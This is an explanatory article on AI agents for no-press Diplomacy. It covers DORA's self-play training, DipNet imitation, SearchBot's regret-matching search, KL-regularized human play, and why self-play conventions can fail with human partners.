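# Human-Regularized Self-Play in Diplomacy and the Tension Between Novel Strategy and Compatibility with People

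## The game, self-play and models of human play

Diplomacy is a board game, first sold in 1959, in which seven players compete for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War. In the no-press version, players may not talk or write to each other, so they can make offers and threats only through the orders they give their pieces. AI researchers have worked on the game since the 1980s, partly because winning almost always takes help from rivals.

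In 2021 a team at Facebook AI Research (now Meta AI) trained an agent named DORA purely by having it play against copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues found that rival programs did very badly against six copies of DORA (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). Among people, however, DORA was an average player at best. It scored 13% (±3%) in a tournament where an even share was about 14% (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). Two agents from the same group, trained with a penalty for departing from human play, came first and third in that tournament's ratings.

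### Orders, support and the score

Each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Renegade Game Studios, the current publisher, describes the draw for powers at the start as the only element of chance. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply center. A power begins with three or four centers and the same number of units, and it can build more units as it gains centers. Whoever controls 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

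On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A player can order a unit to hold its province, move to a neighboring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with three units has some 17,600 combinations (26 × 26 × 26). Later in the game the number often passes 10^20. Researchers call a player's full set of orders for one turn an action, and no program can list and compare every action.

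The support order is where cooperation comes in. All units have equal strength and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a defender. A second unit can add its strength to the attack, and it may belong to a different player. Suppose a German army holds Munich with no help, a French army stands next door in Burgundy, and an Italian army stands next door in Tyrolia. France and Italy would both like Germany gone. The outcome depends on the pair of orders:

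| | Italy attacks Munich | Italy supports a French attack |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks Munich** | Nobody gets in | France takes Munich |
| **France supports an Italian attack** | Italy takes Munich | Nobody moves |

The attack works in two of the four cells, and in both, one player supports the exact move that the other ordered. Support for any other move has no effect. If France and Italy both offer support, neither attacks and Germany keeps Munich. In ordinary Diplomacy they would settle this in conversation, but in the no-press game they have to infer it from habit and from each other's earlier orders.

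Players can also help each other less directly. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes a French army in Paris and a German army in Munich that both try to move to Burgundy, so neither gets in. France can break the tie by supporting its move with its unit in Marseilles, but an Italian attack on Marseilles in the same turn cancels that support. Italy's attack then helps Germany keep France out of Burgundy, even though Germany had no way to request it.

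Many games end without a winner, because experienced players tend to gang up on anyone who gets close to 18 centers. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, list two common ways to score such a draw. Draw-size scoring splits the point equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring, which most of the research uses, gives player i

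score(i) = C(i)² / (C(1)² + C(2)² + … + C(7)²)

where C(i) is the number of centers that player i controls. Take a game that ends with Russia on 14 centers, Turkey on 10, Austria on 6, England on 4 and the other three powers eliminated. The squares are 196, 100, 36 and 16, which add up to 348. Russia therefore scores 196/348, or 56.3%, Turkey 28.7%, Austria 10.3% and England 4.6%. Squaring rewards size: Russia has 41% of the centers and takes 56% of the point. Under draw-size scoring each of the four would have received 25%.

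The seven players' scores always add up to one, so equally good players will average one seventh, or about 14.3%, over many games. Nearly every result in the field has to be compared with this baseline. Some powers start from better positions than others, so a fair test has to spread an agent's games across all seven powers or correct for the ones it was assigned.

Because the total is fixed, Gray and colleagues call Diplomacy a zero-sum game, the same term that people use for chess. In chess, whatever White gains Black loses, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In Diplomacy, the term is accurate for the players as a group but misleading for any two of them, who can both gain at another's expense. Suppose that in the game above Turkey and Austria had each taken two more centers from Russia before the end. The counts would be 10 for Russia, 12 for Turkey, 8 for Austria and 4 for England.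 Turkey's score would rise from 28.7% to 44.4% and Austria's from 10.3% to 19.8%, while Russia's would drop to 30.9%. England's score would also rise slightly, although its center count would be unchanged.

Turkey and Austria thus have an interest in working together, but each also has an interest in turning on the other once Russia is weak. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game. Wizards of the Coast, an earlier publisher, advised players in its rulebook that they need help from others to survive, but that to win "a player must eventually stand alone".

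### Policies, values and self-play

A program that plays Diplomacy usually has two learned parts, a policy and a value function. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given position. It is probabilistic because orders are simultaneous, and an opponent who can predict a player's orders can prepare for them. The value function estimates the score each player can expect from a position. In Gray and colleagues' program, for example, a neural network takes the board position as input and outputs the seven players' expected scores, which add up to one.

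The value of a position depends on how everyone plays from there. For example, the same position for Turkey next to Austria is worth more if people playing Austria tend to keep their alliances than if they tend to break them. A value function learned from one group of players can therefore be inaccurate for another, even if it accounts for the rules and tactics perfectly.

In self-play, an agent produces its own training data by playing all seven seats in a game against itself. At each position, a search procedure usually looks for better actions than the current policy would choose. The training program then adjusts the policy network toward the actions the search selected and the value network toward the results that followed. The cycle repeats with the improved agent, often for millions of positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way without training on any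 human games.

That self-play loop uses no human decisions. If one copy of the agent orders a support and the other copies reliably make the matching move, the support earns a high value and the agent orders it more often, even if a human player would not have made the matching move.

### Learning from human games

Imitation learning trains a network on records of games between people. The network learns to give high probability to whatever the human player did in each position, and it gets no reward for winning. Papers in this area also call the method behavioral cloning and the resulting network an imitation policy.

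DipNet, published by Philip Paquette and colleagues in 2019, was the first neural imitation policy for Diplomacy. They collected more than 150,000 human games and trained a network that reads the map as a graph of neighboring provinces, then writes orders one unit at a time. DipNet beat the previous best Diplomacy programs, which followed handwritten rules, by a wide margin. Gray and colleagues found that it correctly predicts 60.5% of human players' orders. Their own version, which used a revised network and trained only on games from webdiplomacy.net, reached 62.9%. When they also limited training to the actions of players with above-average ratings, a single copy scored 20.2% in games against six copies of DipNet.

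A model can predict people's moves well without playing as well as they do. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play against six copies of a bot at a time, for 35 games per bot. The experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, nearly three times an equal one-seventh share, and 22.5% against the improved imitation network. These results suggest that DipNet plays worse than the players it copies, but they do not establish it, because the experts were surely better than most of the people in the training data and could learn a bot's habits over repeated games.

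The comparison is cleaner in chess, where imitation models are trained on players of a known rating. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of networks trained on roughly 10 million online games for each rating band. The strongest network imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays hundreds of rating points below them. In Go, networks trained on the games of top professionals have reached only the middle of the expert range on online servers.

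Jacob and colleagues attribute the gap in strength between imitation networks and the strong players they imitate to planning. A strong player often chooses a move by looking several moves ahead, while an imitation network has to get from the position to the move in one step. Results from bullet chess support this explanation. Players there have almost no time to calculate and rely on intuition, and the strongest Maia comes much closer to the level of the players it imitates.

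For weak players the effect reverses. The weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they imitate when they always choose their most likely move. Weak players make many mistakes, but different ones, so the group's most common move leaves out many of each player's individual blunders. Imitation therefore averages out some errors but also fails to reproduce deep calculation. For strong players, the failure to reproduce calculation matters more, and Diplomacy offers many opportunities for this failure because a plan may take several turns and need another player's help.

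### Measuring the distance from human play

An agent that starts from human play and then learns to win more will drift away from it, and researchers need a number for how far. One option is human prediction accuracy: how often the policy's most likely order is the one that a human player gave. That is easy to understand, but it ignores everything except the top choice. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions. For an agent's policy π and a fixed policy τ, here the imitation policy, it is

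KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))

where the sum runs over all actions a. In words, it is the average, over the actions that π would choose, of the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under π than under τ. It equals zero when the two policies are the same and is positive otherwise.

Suppose that in some position people attack 90% of the time and hold 10% of the time, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), while the agent does each half the time, so π = (0.5, 0.5). Then

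KL(π‖τ) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

With the two policies swapped, the sum is

KL(τ‖π) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 ≈ 0.37

The two numbers differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The direction matters more as the policies get more extreme. If people hold only once in a thousand times and the agent holds half the time, KL(π‖τ) is about 2.76, while KL(τ‖π) is only about 0.69. If people attack 90% of the time, as before, and the agent always attacks, KL(π‖τ) is only 0.11, while KL(τ‖π) is infinite.

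A penalty on KL(π‖τ) is therefore large for an agent that often plays moves people almost never make, and small for one that drops a move people make occasionally. Jacob and colleagues chose this direction for Diplomacy mostly for practical reasons, since it made the mathematics and the programming easier. They report that the exact form was not critical for their purposes.

### One against six

Diplomacy has seven players, which makes it awkward to compare two programs. Experimenters usually run a one-versus-six test, in which one copy of program A plays many games against six copies of program B, and report A's average score. If the programs are equally good, A averages one seventh, or 14.3%.

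Anthony and colleagues interpret the test using evolutionary biology. If a lone A scores above average in a game with six Bs, A can invade a population of Bs, because it does better than they do and they would gain by switching to A. The test also resembles a program's games with people, where it is the only program and the other six players follow their own habits.

The reverse test puts one B among six As, which can partner with each other. A low score for B shows that an outsider does badly in a group of As. This may be partly because A is the stronger player and partly because the As coordinate their support orders in ways B has not encountered.

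Testing one copy of agent A against six of agent B can give quite a different impression from testing one B against six As. Anthony and colleagues ran both tests on DipNet and a version that Paquette and colleagues had trained further with reinforcement learning. One original DipNet among six retrained copies scored 8.3%, far below the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equal. One retrained copy among six original DipNets scored 15.1%, less than a percentage point above that level. The first result alone would make the extra training look like a great success, but the second shows that it barely helped an agent playing among original DipNets.

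The most useful score for predicting an agent's results with people is the one it gets playing alone against six copies of another agent, though this score depends on which agent fills the other six seats. Researchers usually use six imitation policies to stand in for human players, but these are easy opponents. Gray and colleagues built an agent that plays the best response to an imitation policy, meaning whatever scores highest if everyone else plays exactly as that policy predicts. It scored 67.3% against six copies of DipNet, but 11.1% against six copies of their own stronger program, which looks one turn ahead before it moves.

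## Why self-play can settle on conventions that people do not share

A best response depends on who else is playing, and an agent that learns only by self-play never trains against the people it will later face. This does little harm in chess and Go because of John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, but the theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it does not apply to Diplomacy.

### What an equilibrium guarantees in a two-player game

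In any game, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A two-player zero-sum game also has a fixed value, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will average at least that value whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, call such a strategy unbeatable if neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns having it.

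Matching pennies is the simplest illustration. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's average score is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

At p = 1/2 the first factor is zero, so the average is zero for every q. At p = 0.6, an opponent who notices the bias can always show tails (q = 0), and the first player's average falls to −0.2. Mixing half and half therefore guarantees the game's value of zero without any knowledge of the opponent. But it does not exploit weak opponents. It still averages zero against someone who always shows heads, even though showing heads every time would win every round.

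Many games have more than one equilibrium. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, uses Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards. In equilibrium, the first player can bluff with the worst card anywhere from never to a third of the time, as long as the rest of the strategy fits. All these equilibria are worth −1/18 to the first player.

Two players who have learned different equilibria can still meet without either of them losing anything. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria, and let u be the first player's score, which the second player wants to keep low. Because nobody gains by deviating alone,

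u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The chain starts and ends at the same number, so all four scores must be equal. Game theorists call the equilibrium strategies interchangeable. A self-play agent in such a game only has to reach one of the equilibria. As Leal points out, which one it reaches affects results only against opponents who are not playing an equilibrium strategy themselves.

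Real programs only approximate an equilibrium in large games. Brown and Sandholm note that people eventually learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at StarCraft II and Dota 2. They suggest this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### Where the guarantee stops

Self-play's guarantees in two-player zero-sum games can fail when there is a third player. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a small example called Offense-Defense. Player A can relax or defend, while players B and C can each attack A or each other. An attack on a relaxed A takes one point from A. If B attacks A while C attacks B, C takes a point from B. If B and C attack each other, nothing happens.

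In one equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game, A relaxes while B and C attack each other, and everyone scores zero. If only B switches to attacking A, B gains nothing, because it loses to C the point it takes from A. But if B and C both switch, each gains a point and A loses two. A loses despite playing an equilibrium strategy because an equilibrium only rules out gains by one player deviating alone.

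Equilibrium strategies also stop being interchangeable. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player chooses an equilibrium independently and takes a position in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

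The same problem can arise with only two players when they have interests in common. In the attack on Munich, either France or Italy can attack while the other supports. Bakhtin and colleagues observed in 2021 that each of these choices may be a separate stable equilibrium. An agent that has learned one will fail among players who always use the other.

### A better convention can be a worse reply

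Suppose that two allies can attack together in the north or in the south. Each scores 1 if both attack in the north, 1.2 if both attack in the south, and 0 if they split up. Both conventions are equilibria, since neither ally gains by leaving alone. Now suppose that 95% of people choose north. A newcomer paired with a random person can expect

north: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

south: 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06

If a share s of partners play south, south earns 1.2s and north earns 1 − s. South is the better choice when 1.2s > 1 − s, which is when s is above 1/2.2, or about 45%.

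Self-play can easily settle on attacking in the south. Two copies of an untrained agent might begin by choosing at random, so each attacks south half the time. South then earns 0.6 and north 0.5, so training shifts both copies toward south. This shift makes south even more profitable, until both copies attack there every time and score 1.2. That is 20% more than two people score by following the human convention, but when the agent plays with people, it earns about a sixteenth of what an ordinary north player does.

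Attacking in the south is the better convention in this example, and everyone would gain if all players switched to it. But one player cannot make them all switch, and until nearly half of them do, it is a bad response to how people play.

The starting point decides the outcome here. If the two copies had begun by playing south only 5% of the time, training would have led them to play north. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. A basin can be large for reasons that have little to do with how good the convention is. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes an experiment with four equally rewarded conventions that contained one, one, two and six compatible actions. Agents trained by self-play mostly used the conventions that were easiest to find.

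### Two reasons why a novel move can be good

An agent that learns without human games will sometimes play moves that no person would. Some of these moves are good because of the rules alone. Suppose France has armies in Burgundy and Ruhr, Germany has one army in Munich, and no other unit is near enough to interfere. If France attacks from Burgundy with support from Ruhr, it takes Munich whatever Germany orders. Even if no human player had ever noticed this attack, it would work the first time an agent tried it against people.

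Some novel moves are good only if partners respond in a new way. For example, an attack may need a support order that copies of the agent always give and people never do. Many other Diplomacy moves depend partly on how others respond. Even when the rules guarantee a capture, the value of the resulting position depends on how the neighbors react.

In chess and Go, the rules determine which moves are good. A strong program evaluates a move by assuming the opponent will make the best reply the program can find. If that evaluation is correct, wrongly predicting a human opponent's reply does not leave the program worse off than it calculated.

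In the north-south game, self-play makes the opposite error. It assigns an attack in the south a value of 1.2 because the other copy always joins in, but any other response reduces the score to zero. A stranger, even a strong player, has no reason to join in.

### Why more computation does not help

Bakhtin and colleagues argued in 2022 that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone cannot guarantee good results with people, even given infinite computing power and memory. In the north-south game, for example, an agent with enough computation could find both conventions and calculate the payoff of each. It still could not work out that 95% of people go north, because the rules do not determine which convention people follow.

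Extra training can make an agent do worse with people. The fully trained agent averages 0.06 among people, while one that stopped training early and still chose at random would average about 0.51, halfway between 0.06 and 0.95.

Computation is much more useful once something else has narrowed down the conventions. Gray and colleagues' Diplomacy program uses a policy trained on human games to suggest moves, then searches for an equilibrium among those moves for the current turn. They ran this search several times independently and averaged the strategies. The average was about as close to equilibrium as the individual strategies were, but it should have been much further away if the runs had settled on clashing conventions. The runs were probably compatible because they all relied on the same model of human play, although the test covered only single turns and a short list of moves.

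An agent can get the missing information by watching its partners during a game or by learning from records of earlier games. Some researchers have instead tried training agents without human data to prefer conventions that a stranger might also arrive at.

### Steering self-play toward an existing convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treated the problem as choosing the right equilibrium. An agent about to join a group with an existing convention has a simulator and a few observations of the members' behavior. Ideally, it would list all the game's equilibria and choose the one that best fits the observations. That is impractical in large games, so they used ordinary self-play to search for an equilibrium and the observations to steer the search toward the group's convention.

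In their method, each agent adjusts its policy π to increase

(reward in self-play) + w × Σ ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of a situation s and the action a that a group member took in it. The second term is the usual imitation objective. The weight w was 1 in the experiments. Apart from a constant, raising this term amounts to lowering KL(τ‖π) in the observed situations, where τ is the group's policy. The later Diplomacy agents penalize the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖τ).

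In this method, self-play teaches the agent how to play, so a few observations can be enough to show it which convention to follow. Similarly, a learner driver needs a lot of practice to steer and brake but can see which side of the road to use by glancing at the traffic.

Lerer and Peysakhovich studied a simpler procedure in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other. They proved that if the players' starting policies include actions observed from a convention, that convention's basin of attraction can grow but never shrinks. The proof applies to games in which following a convention becomes more attractive as partners follow it more closely, such as the north-south game.

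The proof does not cover training with a permanent imitation term, which can create equilibria that the original game lacks. In the paper's example, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally all five settle on the same letter, but if one agent has to play A, the other four can settle on B and the group stays split. Lowering the imitation term's weight, w, to zero over time removes this risk, though a fixed w caused no visible problems in the paper's experiments.

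The first experiment was a traffic game for ten agents on a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 separate training runs, agents settled on driving either on the left or on the right. An agent earned much less when placed in a group with the opposite convention. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to steer training to the side of the road that a given group used, but far too few to produce a competent driver by imitation alone.

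In the second experiment, a speaker was given one of three landmarks as the goal and had to identify it to a listener by sending one of 20 symbols. A usable code needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. Speakers and listeners from different training runs could not communicate. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, which only has to match three goals to three symbols. Even with hundreds of observations, it failed badly for listeners, which also have to navigate to the landmark. Self-play combined with a fairly small number of observations produced good listeners.

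That experiment used three meanings. Ten meanings and the same 20 symbols would allow about 670 billion codes, and a human language has many thousands of words and a grammar. Language is the clearest example of the problem in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper. Agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, and they would do poorly with an English speaker even if they understood each other well.

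The third experiment was a version of the Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. An agent earned 1 for stepping on a plant. Both agents earned 5 if they stepped on the stag at the same moment, but an agent that got there alone earned nothing. Ordinary self-play did not produce joint hunting in any run. Untrained partners hardly ever reach the stag together, so plants yield more reward early on and both agents learn to collect only plants.

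Lerer and Peysakhovich trained partner agents to hunt by changing the rewards so that plants were worth nothing and reaching the stag alone earned 0.1. They then trained new agents on the original rewards and added observations of these hunters. With a moderate number of observations, the new agents often learned to hunt. Paired with a hunter, they scored almost as much as two hunters trained together, and more than two ordinary self-play agents paired with each other. Here the group's convention was better than any that self-play alone produced, so the agents lost no reward by following it.

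No people took part in these experiments. The agents joined groups of other trained agents, and the method assumes that a group is already playing an equilibrium. Diplomacy players come close to an equilibrium at best, because they make plenty of mistakes that a stronger player can punish. The agents also had no reason to betray each other, and the paper leaves games with partly conflicting interests to later work. It therefore makes a good case that a little data can select a convention, but it does not show how closely an agent should follow people who also play badly.

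### Why six-player poker was different

Self-play can produce a program that beats people in a game with more than two players, despite DORA's mediocre results with them. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by self-play, with no human games, in eight days on one 64-core server. It then played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at the game. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25, which Brown and Sandholm describe as a very high win rate against such players. In a second test, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 15).

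Pluribus did this without a guarantee, since its training method is proven to reach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. Some of its habits were also new. It made far more donk bets, which open a betting round after the player ended the previous round with a call, than professionals, who usually regard them as a mistake. The match results do not isolate the value of this habit, but it could evidently be part of a winning strategy without cooperative opponents.

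The usual explanation is that poker leaves little room for cooperation. Anthony and colleagues point out that players often fold early, leaving only two in the hand, and that the rules strictly forbid collusion. Diplomacy games are rarely reduced to two players.

MacQueen and Wright turned this idea into something they could measure. They asked how nearly a game with n players splits into separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair, so that a player's score is the sum of the results. Let δ be the largest error in scores that this split causes, and γ the most that a player could gain by deviating in a single two-player game. A strategy learned in self-play then loses at most

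(n − 1)γ + 2δ

when it meets new opponents, compared with its score in training. Both conditions matter. Offense-Defense splits perfectly, so δ is zero, but A's relaxed strategy is a poor one in its separate games with B and C.

They tested the idea on Leduc poker, a three-player game with eight cards, using strategies from many self-play runs. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which limits losses to about 0.026 in the game's payoff units. The limit averaged 2.5 times the worst actual loss when separately trained strategies played each other. Both δ and γ were much higher for a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play strategies do badly with unfamiliar partners. Texas hold'em is too large to check in this way, so it remains a conjecture that Pluribus succeeded for the same reason.

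Germany loses Munich only if one neighbor attacks and the other supports the attack. The harm depends on the combination of France's and Italy's orders, so it cannot be written as the sum of a loss caused by each.

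## What an agent trained from scratch learned

DORA chooses its orders much like SearchBot, Gray and colleagues' program, which combines an imitation network with a search for each turn's equilibrium.

### Looking one turn ahead

SearchBot begins each turn by listing the actions that the imitation policy rates as most likely for each player, usually five per unit, so a player with three units gets 15. It then treats the turn as a complete game in which everyone picks one action from their list and receives an estimated final score. To estimate the scores, SearchBot has the imitation policy play all seven powers for another two or three rounds of movement, then applies its value network to the resulting position.

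Seven players with 15 actions each have about 171 million combinations, too many to evaluate. SearchBot avoids this with regret matching, a procedure in which simulated players repeat the turn many times and shift toward the actions they wish they had chosen. In each repetition, every player draws an action from their current policy π. The player's regret for each action a then changes by

v(a, o) − Σ π(a′) × v(a′, o)

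where o stands for the actions that the other players drew, v is the player's score, and the sum runs over all the player's actions a′. An action gains regret if it would have scored more than the policy's average. In the next repetition, the player chooses among actions with positive regret, in proportion to that regret. One repetition needs about 7 × 15 = 105 evaluations.

In the Munich example, say that capturing the province is worth 1 to the ally who gets it and 0.5 to the ally who helps. France and Italy each start by attacking or supporting with equal probability. In the first repetition, France happens to attack and Italy to support. Given Italy's support, attacking is worth 1 to France and supporting is worth 0, against an average of 0.5, so France's regret is +0.5 for attacking and −0.5 for supporting. Given France's attack, Italy's regret is −0.25 for attacking and +0.25 for supporting.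 From then on, France always attacks and Italy always supports. If the first draw had reversed their roles, Italy would always attack and France would always support.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy in regret matching converges to an equilibrium. With more players, regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Gray and colleagues used regret matching anyway because a similar search had worked in six-player poker. SearchBot ran 256 to 4,096 repetitions per turn, which took 2 to 20 minutes.

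SearchBot scored about half the available points when it played alone against six DipNets, compared with about a fifth for its imitation network without search. It also did well against people, scoring 26.6% (±3.2%) in 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net and ranking 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. The two championship finalists who had scored 22.5% against six copies of the imitation network scored only 5.7% against six SearchBots.

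### How DORA trains

DORA has no human games to supply its short list, so it has to learn which actions are worth considering. A policy proposal network does this job. It starts out untrained, as does the value network. On each turn of a seven-player training game, the program goes through these steps:

1. It draws 250 actions for each player from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely.
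2. It runs 256 repetitions of regret matching on those actions, using the value network to score the positions they lead to.
3. It plays the resulting equilibrium policy, σ, except that 10% of the time it picks one of the candidates at random to see what happens.
4. It saves the position, the policy σ and the value of the equilibrium to each player as training data.

The value network learns to predict the equilibrium value. For a position s, its target is

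r + γ × Σ σ(a) × V(s, a)

where r is any reward received at that point, γ is a discount on later rewards, σ(a) is the probability that the players choose the combination of actions a, and V(s, a) is the network's current estimate for the position that follows. The proposal network learns to give high probability to the actions that σ uses. This is ordinary imitation learning, with DORA's own search in place of a human player. Bakhtin and colleagues call the whole procedure deep Nash value iteration. They proved that an idealized version, with a table instead of networks and every legal action on the list, reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

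In a seven-player game, the value target depends on how the copies have learned to play with each other. Suppose France will average 24% if Italy supports its attack on Munich and 16% if Italy does something else. If copies always give that support, the target for the position before the attack is 24%, but if people give it a quarter of the time, the position is worth only 18% to France in a game with people. The network then uses the inflated 24% to calculate the target for the turn before, so the error spreads backward. DORA therefore learns to steer toward positions that are good only among copies of itself.

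DORA's training loop resembles AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero uses the policy network's probabilities throughout its search, while DORA uses them only to select candidate actions. DORA's search then treats all the candidates equally, regardless of their probabilities.

### Finding actions that the network misses

If the proposal network gives a strong action almost no probability, the agent never considers it and the network never learns that it is strong. Bakhtin and colleagues encountered this problem when their agent played France against a person playing Austria. France had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's supply centers. Austria had six units and more than 4 million valid actions. None of the actions the agent considered for Austria could both force the army out and block its retreat to the east, so the agent rated France's position as strong.

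Exactly two actions could do it, and human players quickly saw them. The army could then escape only west to Piedmont, but France had just ordered another unit there from Marseilles. That blocked the route, and France lost the army.

About 400,000 of Austria's actions are coordinated, meaning that their orders fit together. A random sample of 1,000 of these would include one of the two actions only about 0.5% of the time.

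DORA adapts an older method called double oracle. Double oracle computes an equilibrium over a short list of actions, searches all possible actions for the best response to it, adds that action to the list, and repeats until no addition helps. Diplomacy has too many possible actions to search them all, so DORA takes an action that already has a high probability in the equilibrium, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to the player's units around it. It makes 1,000 such variants during training and adds the best one to the list if that would raise the player's expected score by more than 0.04.

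The method works because a small change to a good plan is far more likely to be good than a random plan, and because nearby units most need to coordinate. In a two-player version of the game, agents trained without double oracle reached an Elo rating of 927. Adding random actions raised the rating only to 956, while adding local variations of good actions raised it to 1,023. The finished DORA found Austria's attack on Tyrolia without the extra step during play, because its proposal network had learned to suggest the attack.

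Austria's attack is a useful novel move because the person who found it shared no conventions with the agent. In a seven-player game, though, the double-oracle step tests each new action against six copies of DORA, so it can just as easily add an action that works only because of the particular way those copies respond.

### Superhuman with two players

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on France vs. Austria, a popular two-player variant with the usual map and rules. It has the same enormous number of actions as the full game, but there are no alliances and the minimax theorem applies.

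Five people, ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th at the variant on webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games in total against DORA. They could play as many practice games as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and 73% as France, which is generally considered the harder side, for an overall score of 87% (±6%). None of the five had a winning record against it.

After a correction for luck, the score was 78%. DORA draws its orders at random from a policy, so it sometimes draws the right one by luck. Suppose it chooses one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the opponent's orders make the first worth 2 and the second worth −3. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If DORA drew the first action, it gained 2 by luck, and Bakhtin and colleagues would subtract that from its result. The correction favors neither side on average, and they committed to using it before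 the games began.

DORA still had serious weaknesses. Bakhtin and colleagues used the same method to train an exploiter, an agent that looks for the best response to DORA rather than an equilibrium. The exploiter won 90.5% of its games against DORA, and 85.8% when DORA also ran the double-oracle step during play. An equilibrium strategy would not lose this often, so DORA was far from one. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that beating one fixed opponent is much easier than being hard to beat, and that in Go, too, one superhuman program can win nearly every game against another.

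In two-player Diplomacy, an agent trained from scratch learned to handle the game's huge number of actions well enough to beat the best human players, so an inability to handle them can't explain what happened next.

### Seven players

In the full game, DORA did extremely well when it filled six seats and poorly when it filled one. Each entry in the table is the average score of one copy of the row agent against six copies of the column agent. All the agents that used search had the same search settings.

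| | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One DipNet** | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| **One SearchBot** | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| **One DORA** | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |

A lone DORA playing six DipNets, which imitate people, scored above the equal share of 14.3% but less than half of what SearchBot scored against them. Against six SearchBots, it scored below an equal share. However, a lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were simply the weaker player.

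Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and later random choices. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. A difference in skill cannot explain both scores, because the better player should have scored more than 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, against six copies of the other. Each run had apparently learned habits that worked among its own copies but not among the other run's.

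The same thing can happen in the toy version of Hanabi that MacQueen and Wright studied, where a hint may come to mean different actions in different training runs.

### Starting from human play

Several teams have tried to keep self-play agents close to human conventions by starting training from a network that already imitates people, but the agents drifted away anyway.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues made the first attempt in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). They had DipNet play all seven powers for about a million steps, with rewards for capturing supply centers as well as for the final result. In tests by Anthony and colleagues, the retrained network was hardly better than the original when it played among original DipNets. Gray and colleagues measured a somewhat larger gain, with a score of 18.9%. Neither test supports Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 claim that the retrained network was worse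 among imitation agents.

DipNet's cooperation got worse after retraining. Paquette and colleagues measured how often players supported another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without it. In games among original DipNets, 7.4% of support orders went to another power, and 10.2% of those were effective. Among retrained copies, 9.1% went to another power, but only 5.3% of those were effective. Effective support for other powers therefore fell from about 0.75% of all support orders to about 0.48%, compared with about 1.1% in human no-press games.

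These copies had not found a better convention of their own. They offered each other help more often, but a smaller share of it was useful. Paquette and colleagues compare this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where simple reinforcement learning also fails to learn cooperation. In that repeated game, each player always gains in the short run by betraying the other.

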